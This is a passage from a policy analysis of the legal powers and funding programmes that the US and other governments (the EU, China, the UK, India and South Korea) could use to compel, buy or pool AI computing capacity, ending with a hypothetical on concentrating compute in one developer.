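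OpenAI also reached an agreement with the department. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal kept prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Lee and colleagues explain that OpenAI built protections into its technical systems and arranged for its staff to work alongside the government's, instead of asking for contractual bans. The dispute with Anthropic may therefore have been mainly about who would control the limits.

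Anthropic challenged the department's two designations in separate courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws. In August a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk.

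On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

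Both rulings concern what the government may refuse to use or buy, not what it may force a company to sell, so the legal questions about the original threat remain open.

### The Sable pipeline

The most direct recent test of Title I is the March 2026 order that Sable Offshore sought for its pipeline, which had been closed since a rupture in 2015. On 3 March the Office of Legal Counsel advised that such an order could override state environmental and permit laws. The office relied partly on the Act's protection from lawsuits, which it called "the Nation's necessity defense to state law". It also concluded that an order could displace parts of a consent decree, a court-approved settlement from 2020 that gave California's fire marshal a say over any restart. The office accepted Sable's account of the facts without checking it. The Energy Department issued the order ten days after the opinion.

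The courts have since disagreed about what the order did. California sued on 31 March. In April a state judge refused to lift an injunction against Sable, according to the Miami Herald. In July a federal judge, Dolly Gee, dismissed Sable's suit, which used the order to challenge Santa Barbara County's refusal of permits. She found that Sable had not identified any contracts that would have to give way to ones prioritised under the order, and wrote that the company appeared to be wrong in law to think it didn't need to.

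On 19 August another federal judge in the same district, Stephen Wilson, ruled for the government. He held that the order overrode any state law that conflicted with running the pipeline, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. He also changed the consent decree to replace the fire marshal with a federal regulator. Sable still had to pay about $1.45 million for violating the decree earlier. California appealed at once, and the federal government's brief was due on 16 October. Legal experts quoted in *Feds Gain Ground in Energy Permit Turf War With States* could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the Act overrides state regulation of energy projects.

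Judge Gee's reasoning could limit the government's power over compute. If Title I always requires a contract to prioritise, officials could not tell a cloud company to divert chips to a favoured project unless someone placed an order and paid for it. This would undermine allocation without a purchase, although the Act lists allocation as a separate power, and Judge Gee did not have to decide how far it extends.

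Judge Wilson's ruling, if it survives, would be most useful to AI companies that want an order. Data centre developers often need state and local permits for construction, gas turbines and water. A politically connected developer could ask for an order to build or run a site for a defence project, then use it to override a state's refusal to grant a permit. Dodge and Tucker expect more companies with such connections to try this. Such an order would add to one project's compute without taking any from an unwilling owner, and state officials and neighbours would be the most likely to sue.

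### Five things the government might demand

Applied to an AI project, these arguments give quite different results depending on what the government wants.

| Demand | Likely power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips that a cloud company normally rents out | Priority order | Little, if the project serves defence |
| Chips already rented to others | Priority order, or allocation for larger amounts | Possible need for presidential findings; claims by displaced tenants |
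| A developer's own research cluster | Allocation order | Proof that priority orders are not enough |
| Model weights | Compelled contract or allocation | The company may never have sold them; compensation for trade secrets |
| Retraining a model | Compelled contract for a new service | Baker's reading, major questions and free speech |

A US order would have the strongest legal basis if it covered idle chips that a company normally rents out. The government would be buying an ordinary service at the ordinary price, and no other customer would lose anything. But with demand for compute as high as it was in 2026, a large project would soon need chips that other customers were using. The legal basis would be nearly as strong there, because rated orders are meant to take priority over unrated ones.

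The government would need an allocation order to get a research cluster that its developer has never rented out, and the Commerce Department's rules treat such orders as a last resort. It would find one hard to justify while cloud companies still had chips it could order. Even if it succeeded, the project would get the machines without any right to the work of the people who run them.

Model weights fit awkwardly under a law about scarcity because they are a file, and a developer can hand over a copy and keep using its own. A company that sells access to a model but never the weights can also argue that the weights are not a product it supplies. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. If the government gave a frontier developer's weights to a competitor's project, the compensation could be many billions of dollars.

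Forced retraining is the demand with the weakest legal basis. The company would have to make something new, using its own researchers, and might have to express values it rejects. The government might do better to order chips and have its own contractors train a model on them, which would avoid most of these objections but take longer.

### Compliance without an order

The government may get what it wants without settling these legal questions. Baker observes that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", and Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth needed only a credible threat, not a victory in court.

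The incentives favour giving in, especially for a cloud company. Suppose officials ask for 20,000 chips for 90 days and mention the Act. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the company would earn $108 million from the government instead of from other customers, so it would mainly lose some goodwill by agreeing. Under a formal order, the Act would also protect it from those customers' lawsuits. Refusing a formal order could lead to prosecution and put other government business at risk. The four companies that share the Defense Department's main cloud contract can earn up to a combined $9 billion from it. Anthropic warns in its petition that the September ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

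A threat is also harder to challenge than an order, because a company that has received only a telephone call has no order to show a judge. Bullock expected that Anthropic would respond to a formal order by complying under protest and asking a court to suspend it, which a court can sometimes do within days.

But threats do not always work. Anthropic refused despite the deadline. Other developers had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work before the threat became public, so their agreement is not good evidence that the threat worked. Vaccine makers cooperated with the Biden administration's softer approach during the pandemic, but they also had large contracts and a strong interest in succeeding.

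The First Amendment limits some government threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing others for their speech. An official who pressed a cloud company to drop a developer for publicly criticising the government would risk a lawsuit on those grounds. If the official instead asked for the same chips for a defence project without mentioning the developer, the developer would have great difficulty proving that its criticism was the reason.

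## Pooling compute by money and agreement

American officials have so far rented compute for their AI projects or accepted it as a gift, rather than compelling companies to provide it, and they have helped pay for the electricity that new data centres need. The Defense Production Act also supports softer methods than compulsion, since Title III lets the President spend money to expand production and section 708 gives competitors some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate for the national defence.

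### Title III and its $50 million threshold

Under Title III the government can lend to a company, guarantee a private loan, buy a product, or commit to buying one later. A purchase commitment works rather like insurance against low demand. Suppose a cloud company will build a 20,000-chip cluster only if it can count on $2.50 an hour for every chip in the first year. The government could promise to rent, at that price, any chips that other customers don't. If other customers rent them all, the government pays nothing. If 6,000 go unrented all year, the government pays about $131 million and can use them itself. Either way the country has 20,000 more chips, whereas a priority order only changes who uses the existing ones.

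The Act counts services among the "industrial resources" that the President may buy, so rented compute probably qualifies. Before buying a resource, the President must determine in writing that it is essential to the national defence, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that buying it is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

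Large sums need more than these findings. If loan guarantees for one shortage would exceed $50 million in total, the U.S. Code (2023) requires the President to notify two committees of Congress and wait 30 days. For purchases above that total, Congress must pass a law authorising them. It did so in 2009 for high-purity beryllium, a metal with military uses, allowing up to $85 million, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

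The ordinary $50 million ceiling would rule out any large purchase of compute, because at $2.50 per chip-hour that sum rents 50,000 chips for less than 17 days. But the President can waive both the ceiling and the findings during a national emergency, or to avert a shortage that would severely impair national defence capability.

### The April 2026 determinations

President Trump used that waiver on 20 April 2026 in five determinations on energy. According to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*, they cover coal, petroleum, natural gas, grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. The last two matter most for data centres.

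The determination on the grid, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), covers transformers, power lines, substations and the factories that supply them. The one on large-scale infrastructure, published under the same title, also covers engineering, buying sites, obtaining permits and early financing. ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* notes that projects often fail at these early stages. Both determinations make the three findings, then waive the requirement to make them and the $50 million ceiling.

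Neither document mentions AI, chips or data centres. The wording easily covers a substation that serves a data centre, but not the computers inside the data centre. The determinations could still affect compute a good deal, because electricity limits where companies can build. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that companies plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres in the grid operator PJM's region, equal to about 30 per cent of its peak demand in summer 2025.

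The determinations came with no money of their own. The Energy Department has paid for projects from $1 billion that Congress set aside for the Act in July 2025, which remains available until 30 September 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* warns that the Defense Department may already have committed some of it to a deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. By late October 2026 the Energy Department had announced these awards:

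| Project | Announced | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| 13 coal-fired power plants | 4 June | $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | 4 June | $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | 16 October | $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | 19 October | $42 million |

Coal received $500 million of the $592 million. In *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*, the Department of Energy justifies the coal awards by citing the need for reliable power and exports to allies.

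The power-line award helps data centres most. Its official name includes "Large Load Growth", and large loads are mostly data centres and factories. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026), better cables and monitoring on existing routes will add about 290 megawatts of capacity over a 48-month project. That is less than a quarter of the IT power at Colossus 2, and data centres will share the new capacity with ordinary customers.

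Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) notes that Republican candidates in contested races appeared at several of the announcements. Congress had not specified in the law how to spend the money. An administration with a similar fund for compute could favour a politically friendly AI developer just as easily.

Subsidies also leave open who pays if the expected data centres are never built. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres added $6.5 billion to the $16.4 billion total of one auction for future generating capacity, mostly through forecasts of new demand. In March 2026 large technology companies pledged to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need. New York's governor still imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, partly to protect other customers from these costs. Sofi argues that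 no single institution can settle who pays, because federal regulators oversee the wholesale market and states oversee most retail bills.

The federal government can avoid some local obstacles by offering its own land. Lyons-Burt (2026) reports in *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch* that the Energy Department is opening federal sites and using its laboratories to help power data centres. This gives officials some choice over who builds, without taking anything from existing owners.

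### Could rival developers pool their clusters?

A government can pay for new capacity, but it might also want several companies to combine what they already have. Antitrust law makes such cooperation risky. The law firm White & Case (2020) explains that some agreements between competitors are illegal in themselves and can lead to criminal prosecution and lawsuits for three times the damage caused.

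Section 708 offers a defence. The FTC, the federal agency that shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, gives the example of shipping companies that agree to make vessels available to the military in an emergency. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it.
2. An official with delegated authority consults the Attorney General and the FTC, then gets the Attorney General's approval to talk to industry.
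3. Companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. Antitrust officials attend, and someone keeps a full transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do.

The agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed. The government must actively supervise it and can end it at any time. A company that relies on the defence must prove that it followed the agreement, and loses the defence if its real purpose was to break antitrust law.

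Suppose three developers, each with 500,000 chips, want to lend 100,000 apiece to a joint project that repairs flaws in military software. They would have to discuss how much capacity each has and which of its own projects it will delay. An approved agreement could cover those discussions, but not a side deal to raise prices for commercial customers. The statute's wording is broad enough to cover a project like this, and the President would probably have little trouble finding that a threat exists.

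The practical difficulties are greater. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their cloud companies would probably have to join too. The clusters are far apart and use different chips, so they would suit many separate searches for software flaws much better than one large training run. Developers would also worry about revealing their plans to each other, although the government can close meetings and withhold trade secrets from the public record.

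Section 708 also cannot make anyone join. If one of the three developers stayed out, it would keep 500,000 chips for its own work while each of the others had 400,000. Each would therefore want the others to sign first. An allocation order avoids this problem by cutting everyone's capacity at once.

A voluntary agreement can hurt people who never consented to it. During an emergency, a company that breaks a contract mainly to carry out the agreement has a defence if the customer sues, though it must limit the damage as far as it can. A small firm could therefore lose access to the chips it rents even if no official ordered it.

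The procedure is slow. President Trump delegated the section 708 power for COVID-19 on 27 March 2020, and the first pandemic agreement, on medical supplies, took effect on 17 August. But the federal government has standing rules for these agreements, and section 708 has no expiry date, so it would remain in force even if Titles I and III lapsed on 11 December 2026.

### Donated computing time in 2020

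The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium was much quicker to set up. The White House, the Energy Department and IBM launched it in March 2020. Its members included national laboratories, NASA, universities and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each offered time on its own machines and kept control of them.

Researchers applied through a single website. Expert reviewers considered how much a project might help against the disease, whether its method would work, and whether it needed a powerful computer. The consortium then matched each approved project with a suitable machine. Scientists used the machines to screen molecules as possible drugs, model the virus's proteins and simulate how droplets travel through air. This was mostly early-stage research, and it would be hard to show that any particular treatment depended on it.

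The consortium is a good precedent for sharing compute among many scientific projects, but a weaker one for a large AI project. Most of its work could run as separate jobs on separate machines, and the donors were not competing with the scientists they helped. A developer asked to give up a training cluster for a rival's model would have much more to lose than they did.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a larger and longer effort of the same kind. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but cites no power under the Defense Production Act and gives it no priority rating. The order directs the Energy Department to work with companies through research partnerships and similar agreements,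 and the mission depends on money from Congress.

The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computers, including those of industry partners, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge. The platform is meant to give researchers shared access to the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data and AI models. The government released 26 challenges in February 2026, according to Skinner (2026), and the department unveiled the platform within the first year.

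In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported commitments from more than 15 agencies. These include data and research facilities as well as grants, so the government cannot spend the full $5 billion on chips. The Energy Department selected 278 projects that month. In October it added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, on subjects from fusion energy to enzyme design, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The mission therefore spreads compute over hundreds of projects rather than concentrating it on one frontier model.

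*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 industry partners made commitments in October, led by Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. By November, industry had committed $2.5 billion in all, and the mission's consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July to about 70. Part of the $2.5 billion is access to AI models, which costs the donor less than its list price and may win future customers.

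Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft would provide at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says "we are limited by funding" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also disputed reports that his office diverted money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

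### How far consent would stretch

Officials have good reasons to seek a company's agreement before issuing an order. A willing company supplies engineers as well as chips, and it has no reason to go to court. Companies can also agree quickly if the government offers enough money. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 by agreement in the spring of 2026, and a priority order for the same site would hardly have been faster. Building new infrastructure takes much longer, but an order cannot speed that up much either.

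Gifts have probably been small. If the entire $2.5 billion for Genesis were spent on compute at $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cover about 114,000 chips for a year. Even this generous estimate is only about 1 per cent of what the five American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025.

The government could get more computing capacity by agreement if it paid, but at present it would run out of money well before it ran out of willing sellers. At the same price, 300,000 chips would cost about $6.6 billion a year, and a million would cost about $22 billion. The Defense Department's $30.4 billion request would cover a million chips for a year, but most of it is for other things, and all but about $400 million depends on a special budget bill.

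If Congress provided the money, companies would probably start to refuse requests somewhere between several hundred thousand and a million chips, by a rough estimate. A million is about what Anthropic or Meta's AI laboratory had at the end of 2025, so a government that wanted that many within a few months would have to ask at least one leading developer to fall behind its rivals. If it could wait a year, it could buy much more without displacing anyone, because the industry is adding capacity so quickly.

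A company may also refuse a much smaller request if it objects to the purpose. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in February 2026 was about how the military could use Claude, so offering to rent more chips at a better price would not have settled it.

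## Powers and programmes in other countries

Most governments outside the United States have steered compute the way the US government has, by buying it or subsidising its users. Many can also compel private firms, but usually only in an emergency, and their laws rarely mention computing. A minister who wanted to use these powers to obtain rented chips would have to rely on laws written for factory output, fuel or face masks.

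### European orders for chips

The European Union has had its own version of the American rated order since September 2023. Article 26 of its Chips Act (Regulation 2023/1781) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require certain chip factories to accept an order and fill it before any others. The Commission can do this only during a "crisis stage", whereas American agencies can place rated orders at any time. A crisis stage requires significant shortages of chips or their inputs that prevent the supply or repair of essential products badly enough to harm critical sectors. The Council, where national governments vote, activates the crisis stage by qualified majority for up to 12 months, and can extend it.

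The customer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must already have tried to protect itself from the shortage. A European AI company that wanted more chips only to keep up with an American rival would not qualify. A cloud operator might qualify, because the Act counts digital infrastructure as a critical sector.

The Commission can give these orders only to factories that hold one of two official labels, "integrated production facility" or "open EU foundry", and to firms that agreed to accept them in return for public money. Companies apply for the labels, which bring benefits such as faster permits, so these firms have all in some sense agreed to the orders beforehand. The one exception is a chipmaker that receives a priority order from a foreign government. It must tell the Commission, which may then impose its own order during a crisis if the foreign order significantly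 affects critical sectors.

The order must set a fair price, and the Commission must hear from the company before issuing it. The Commission may not issue the order if the factory lacks the capacity or would suffer particular hardship. As in the United States, a company that complies is not liable to customers whose contracts it breaks as a result. Refusing to comply risks a penalty of up to 1.5 per cent of the company's daily turnover for each working day. For a firm with sales of €10 billion a year, that is up to about €410,000 a day, while the maximum American fine is $10,000.

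These orders would produce few AI chips, because the EU gets almost all of them from the United States and Asia. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal published on 3 June, would replace the 2023 law but keep the crisis stage and the priority orders almost unchanged. It would apply the orders to a new group of officially recognised projects, including a planned factory for advanced chips that might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. The Commission could then have some AI chips to direct. The Commission can now demand information from chip companies only during a crisis, and the proposal would let it do so beforehand as well.

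The Council is not publicly known to have activated the crisis stage. It did not do so in autumn 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia left European carmakers short of simple chips. On 30 September the Dutch government had used its 1952 Goods Availability Act to give a minister power to block decisions at the Chinese-owned company, because it feared the owner would move production and technology abroad. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, where the company packaged most of its chips. The minister suspended the order on 19 November. A European government that seized control of AI hardware would be even more exposed to such retaliation, since nearly all the replacement chips would have to come from abroad.

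### Requests under the EU's emergency law

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2747, has applied since May 2026. It covers crises in the wider economy but leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act. A Taiwanese diplomatic briefing, *歐盟「內部市場市場緊急與韌性法IMERA」簡介* (2024), sets out the steps. The Council must first declare an emergency, for up to six months at a time, and adopt a list of goods and services relevant to the crisis. If a listed product is in severe and persistent shortage and nothing else has worked, the Commission may ask companies to prioritise making or supplying it.

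A company can refuse such a request. It risks a penalty only if it expressly accepts the request and then deliberately, or through gross negligence, fails to fulfil it. The requests also concern products, so they would suit servers or cooling equipment better than rented computing time. So neither EU law lets the Commission make a cloud company give its chips to an AI project.

National governments can go further. France rewrote its requisition law in August 2023, and the cabinet may now requisition any person, goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to, among other things, activities essential to the life of the nation. "Services" would fairly clearly include cloud computing, and because the threat need only be foreseeable, the government can act before the harm begins. France is not known to have used this power on a data centre.

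### How the EU shares out its own computers

The EU has its own chips to allocate through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which it runs with participating countries. EuroHPC JU owns or part-owns a network of public supercomputers and is adding 19 "AI Factories", centres that combine computers suited to AI with technical help for users. Its *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) reserves up to 30 per cent of the EU's share of computing time for industrial innovation and up to 25 per cent for AI in science, and gives small firms and start-ups free access.

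Companies can apply in three ways, according to IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from the Czech national supercomputing centre.

| Route | Chip-hours | How applicants are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | First come, first served, if the project is technically feasible; two working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | The same; four working days |
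| Large Scale | 50,000–2,400,000 | Expert review, about two weeks after each cut-off date |

EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* lists three criteria for the scientific route: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Projects that have already won certain EU grants have priority and need no further evaluation, so the officials who award those grants in effect allocate computing time too.

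The largest ordinary award, 2.4 million chip-hours, is equivalent to running about 274 chips continuously for a year and is worth $6 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. This is useful to a start-up adapting an existing model but far too little to train a leading one.

The EU held a competition to allocate public computing capacity to an AI project. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered a single winner up to 2.5 per cent of its total computing capacity for a year to train a model equivalent to one with at least 400 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which will release an open model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The Commission favoured one project, but it left at least 97.5 per cent of the public capacity for other users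 and took none from private owners.

In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids to build as many as seven "AI Gigafactories", with the EU and national governments promising to buy computing time in them. EuroHPC JU expects this to draw in more than €20 billion of private investment, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Bids closed on 12 November, the winners are due in early 2027, and operations should begin within 18 months of that. EuroHPC JU's governing board chooses the winners, with advice from an independent panel. National governments have no part in evaluating the bids, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*.

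### China: a sweeping law and informal direction

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 is the most broadly worded law discussed here. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress may order a general or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. If the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission may act without waiting for the committee's order, reporting to it as they do so.

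Once mobilisation begins and state reserves run short, the authorities may requisition "civilian resources", meaning facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that organisations or individuals own or use. A data centre is a facility full of equipment, so it fits this definition much more easily than it fits the American seizure laws. Military units state what they need, and local governments carry out the requisition. Every organisation must comply, with no exception for private or foreign-owned companies. Afterwards the authorities must return the property and compensate the owner for direct economic losses. A separate article allows the authorities to control whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks.

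China has never declared a mobilisation under this law. Local officials have requisitioned property in civil emergencies, though not always lawfully. In February 2020 the city of Dali, in Yunnan province, requisitioned a shipment of surgical masks on its way to Chongqing. Higher authorities ordered the masks returned and punished the officials. They might respond similarly if a provincial government took chips bound for another province's AI laboratory.

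In peacetime, Chinese policy relies on planning and subsidies. In December 2023 five central bodies, led by the state planning agency, published a plan for a national integrated computing network. It would link data centres in eight hub regions so that a user in Shanghai could run work on spare machines in Guizhou. The target was for the hubs to receive more than 60 per cent of new capacity by the end of 2025. The plan sets out how to match users with machines but does not give the government power to take machines from anyone.

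Chinese cities also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $83 million) in vouchers. If they covered the whole bill at $2.50 per chip-hour, they would pay for about 3,800 chips for a year. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year but no more than 10 million to each recipient, so at least 50 organisations must share the full amount. Vouchers like these spread compute among many small developers instead of helping one company become dominant.

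The Chinese government has published no orders allocating scarce chips among firms, so the evidence that it decides who gets them comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun intervening in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output, and that they gave Huawei priority. If the report is right, this is the closest any government has come to an allocation order for AI hardware. But it is weak evidence that the government compels private owners, because state bodies are SMIC's largest shareholders. Huawei also sells most of its AI chips to others, so giving it priority at the factory doesn't determine which developers get them.

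Other reports suggest that officials influence developers too. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training failed for technical reasons, and the company went back to Nvidia's. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips in total, while other companies waited for permission. Deciding who may import chips gives the government strong control because domestic factories produce so few, and it doesn't require declaring an emergency.

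### The United Kingdom

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, including ones that requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The Act defines damage to human welfare by a fixed list, which includes loss of life and disruption of energy, communications or health services. Ministers can make the regulations only if the need is urgent and existing law is too slow or too weak to meet it.

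Falling behind another country in AI does not fit this definition, but a cyberattack that was shutting down hospitals might. Ministers could then requisition a data centre to help fight the attack. The regulations would have to be proportionate, and courts can strike them down for breaching human rights, including the right to property. They would lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approved them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers could make new ones. In 30 days a cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours, which is enough for a good deal of defensive work but less than a large training run needs.

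No British government has used Part 2. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament instead. The last notable requisition was in 1982, when the government took over merchant ships, including the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2*, for the Falklands War. It used the royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining powers that do not come from statute. A government at war might try to requisition a data centre in the same way, but the courts have held since 1920 that it cannot use the prerogative to avoid conditions that Parliament has set for the same power.

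Britain ordinarily allocates time on its own machines. The AI Research Resource began with Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, allocates time through calls for applications with published criteria. In January 2025 the government accepted a proposal to add programme directors who could quickly commit large amounts of compute to projects of national importance. This would be faster than peer review, but much would depend on each director's judgement. In 2023 the government had also promised priority access to its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, a rare case of a state giving priority to safety research.

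### India and South Korea

India's government offers unusually cheap computing capacity, most of which it does not own. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, private cloud companies bid to supply chips and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the users' costs. By late 2025 the scheme had about 38,000 chips, available at an average subsidised price of roughly 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour.

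The government also chose particular developers to build Indian models. In April 2025 it selected the first, a Bengaluru start-up called Sarvam AI, from 67 applicants and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. That is about 11 per cent of the late-2025 total, a far larger share than the EU's competition offered. The government chose eleven more developers that year. The largest award, worth about 9.9 billion rupees, went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

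South Korea bought about 13,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2025, for roughly $1 billion, through the cloud companies Naver, NHN and Kakao. That August the government chose five teams to build national AI models, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and planned to remove the weakest in stages. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25. In January 2026 the government dropped NC AI and Naver. Naver had reused part of a Chinese model, which broke the rule that teams build their own. The awards of chips were conditional, so the government could move them to better teams without a legal fight.

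Both countries also have compulsory powers over goods, which they used for masks in 2020. India's Essential Commodities Act of 1955 lets the government control the production, supply and distribution of listed commodities without declaring an emergency. Chips are not on the list, but the government can add a commodity after consulting the states. South Korea's Price Stabilization Act applies when rising prices and shortages threaten daily life and the economy. In March 2020 the government used it to make mask manufacturers sell 80 per cent of their output through public channels. Either law might cover sales of AI chips, but not the rental of chips already in a data centre, because that is a service.

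### Compared with the United States

| | Emergency trigger | Compulsion of private owners | Published criteria for choosing AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None for an ordinary priority order; findings to control the civilian market | Yes, and probably includes rented compute | None for compulsory orders beyond a link to national defence |
| European Union | Crisis stage or emergency, declared by the Council | Certain chip factories only | Yes, for public computers |
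| China | Mobilisation for formal requisition; none for informal direction | Yes, very broad in law | For vouchers, but not for scarce chips |
| United Kingdom | Urgent threat of serious damage | Yes, for up to 30 days at a time | Yes, for public computers |
| India | None, but the government must list the commodity | Goods only | Yes, for subsidised chips |
| South Korea | Shortage and rising prices | Goods only | Yes, with a points system |

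In the United States, the Defense Department can send a cloud company a rated order for a military project without a vote or a declared emergency. The European Commission could not make such a demand, and British ministers could do so only in response to a threat that Parliament recognised as urgent. China's formal legal powers take longer to invoke than America's, but the central government may be able to secure computing capacity through an informal request instead.

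Governments publish selection criteria mainly when they are giving away computing time that they own or have paid for. In Europe, a start-up that asks for 50,000 free chip-hours has to explain its merits to a panel of experts. None of these laws would require a government that took 50,000 chips from a private company to show that its project was better than the one it displaced.

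## Gathering compute in a single project

In a hypothetical country, five developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the leading compute. These shares are close to Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025. To increase the largest developer's lead, the government uses allocation orders to give it half or all of the other four developers' compute.

If the government moves half of the remaining compute to the leader, the leader's share rises from 30 to 65 per cent, and its training runs can be 2.2 times as large without taking longer. If the government moves all of the remaining compute, they can be 3.3 times as large.

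An order to gather compute saves more time when the industry is growing slowly. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the trend that Berg and Ho (2025) use in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, the leader would have reached a run 3.3 times as large by itself in about ten months. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the recent rate for sales of AI chips, it would have needed about 16 months.

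| | No order | Half the rest | All the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of compute | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| Relative size of its training runs | 1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Time saved if runs grow fourfold a year | – | 7 months | 10 months |
| Time saved if runs grow 2.5-fold a year | – | 10 months | 16 months |

The order also has to cover new chips, or the leader's advantage soon shrinks. Suppose the country has 100 units of compute, 30 of them held by the leader, and the total triples in a year, as the world's stock roughly did in 2025. If the order moved only the existing chips to the leader, and developers bought new ones in their old proportions, the leader would have 160 units after a year, compared with 90 without the order. Its gain from the order would have fallen from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

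### Chips, sites, customers and experiments

Compute is not all interchangeable, although these figures assume it is. Suppose that 30 of the 70 units the leader receives are chips that run at half speed until its engineers adapt its software to them. The leader then has the equivalent of 85 units at first, and its training runs can be 2.8 times as large instead of 3.3.

The distance between data centres may matter more, because an order changes who uses a data centre but not how many chips it holds. If two fifths of each developer's compute is at its largest site, the leader's best site has 12 units both before and after the order, so a training run that has to fit on one site would be no larger. If the leader could spread a run across all five developers' main sites without losing speed, it would have 40 units for that run. The real gain would lie between these two cases, and would be greatest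 for work that divides easily, such as small experiments or having a model produce practice answers for its own training.

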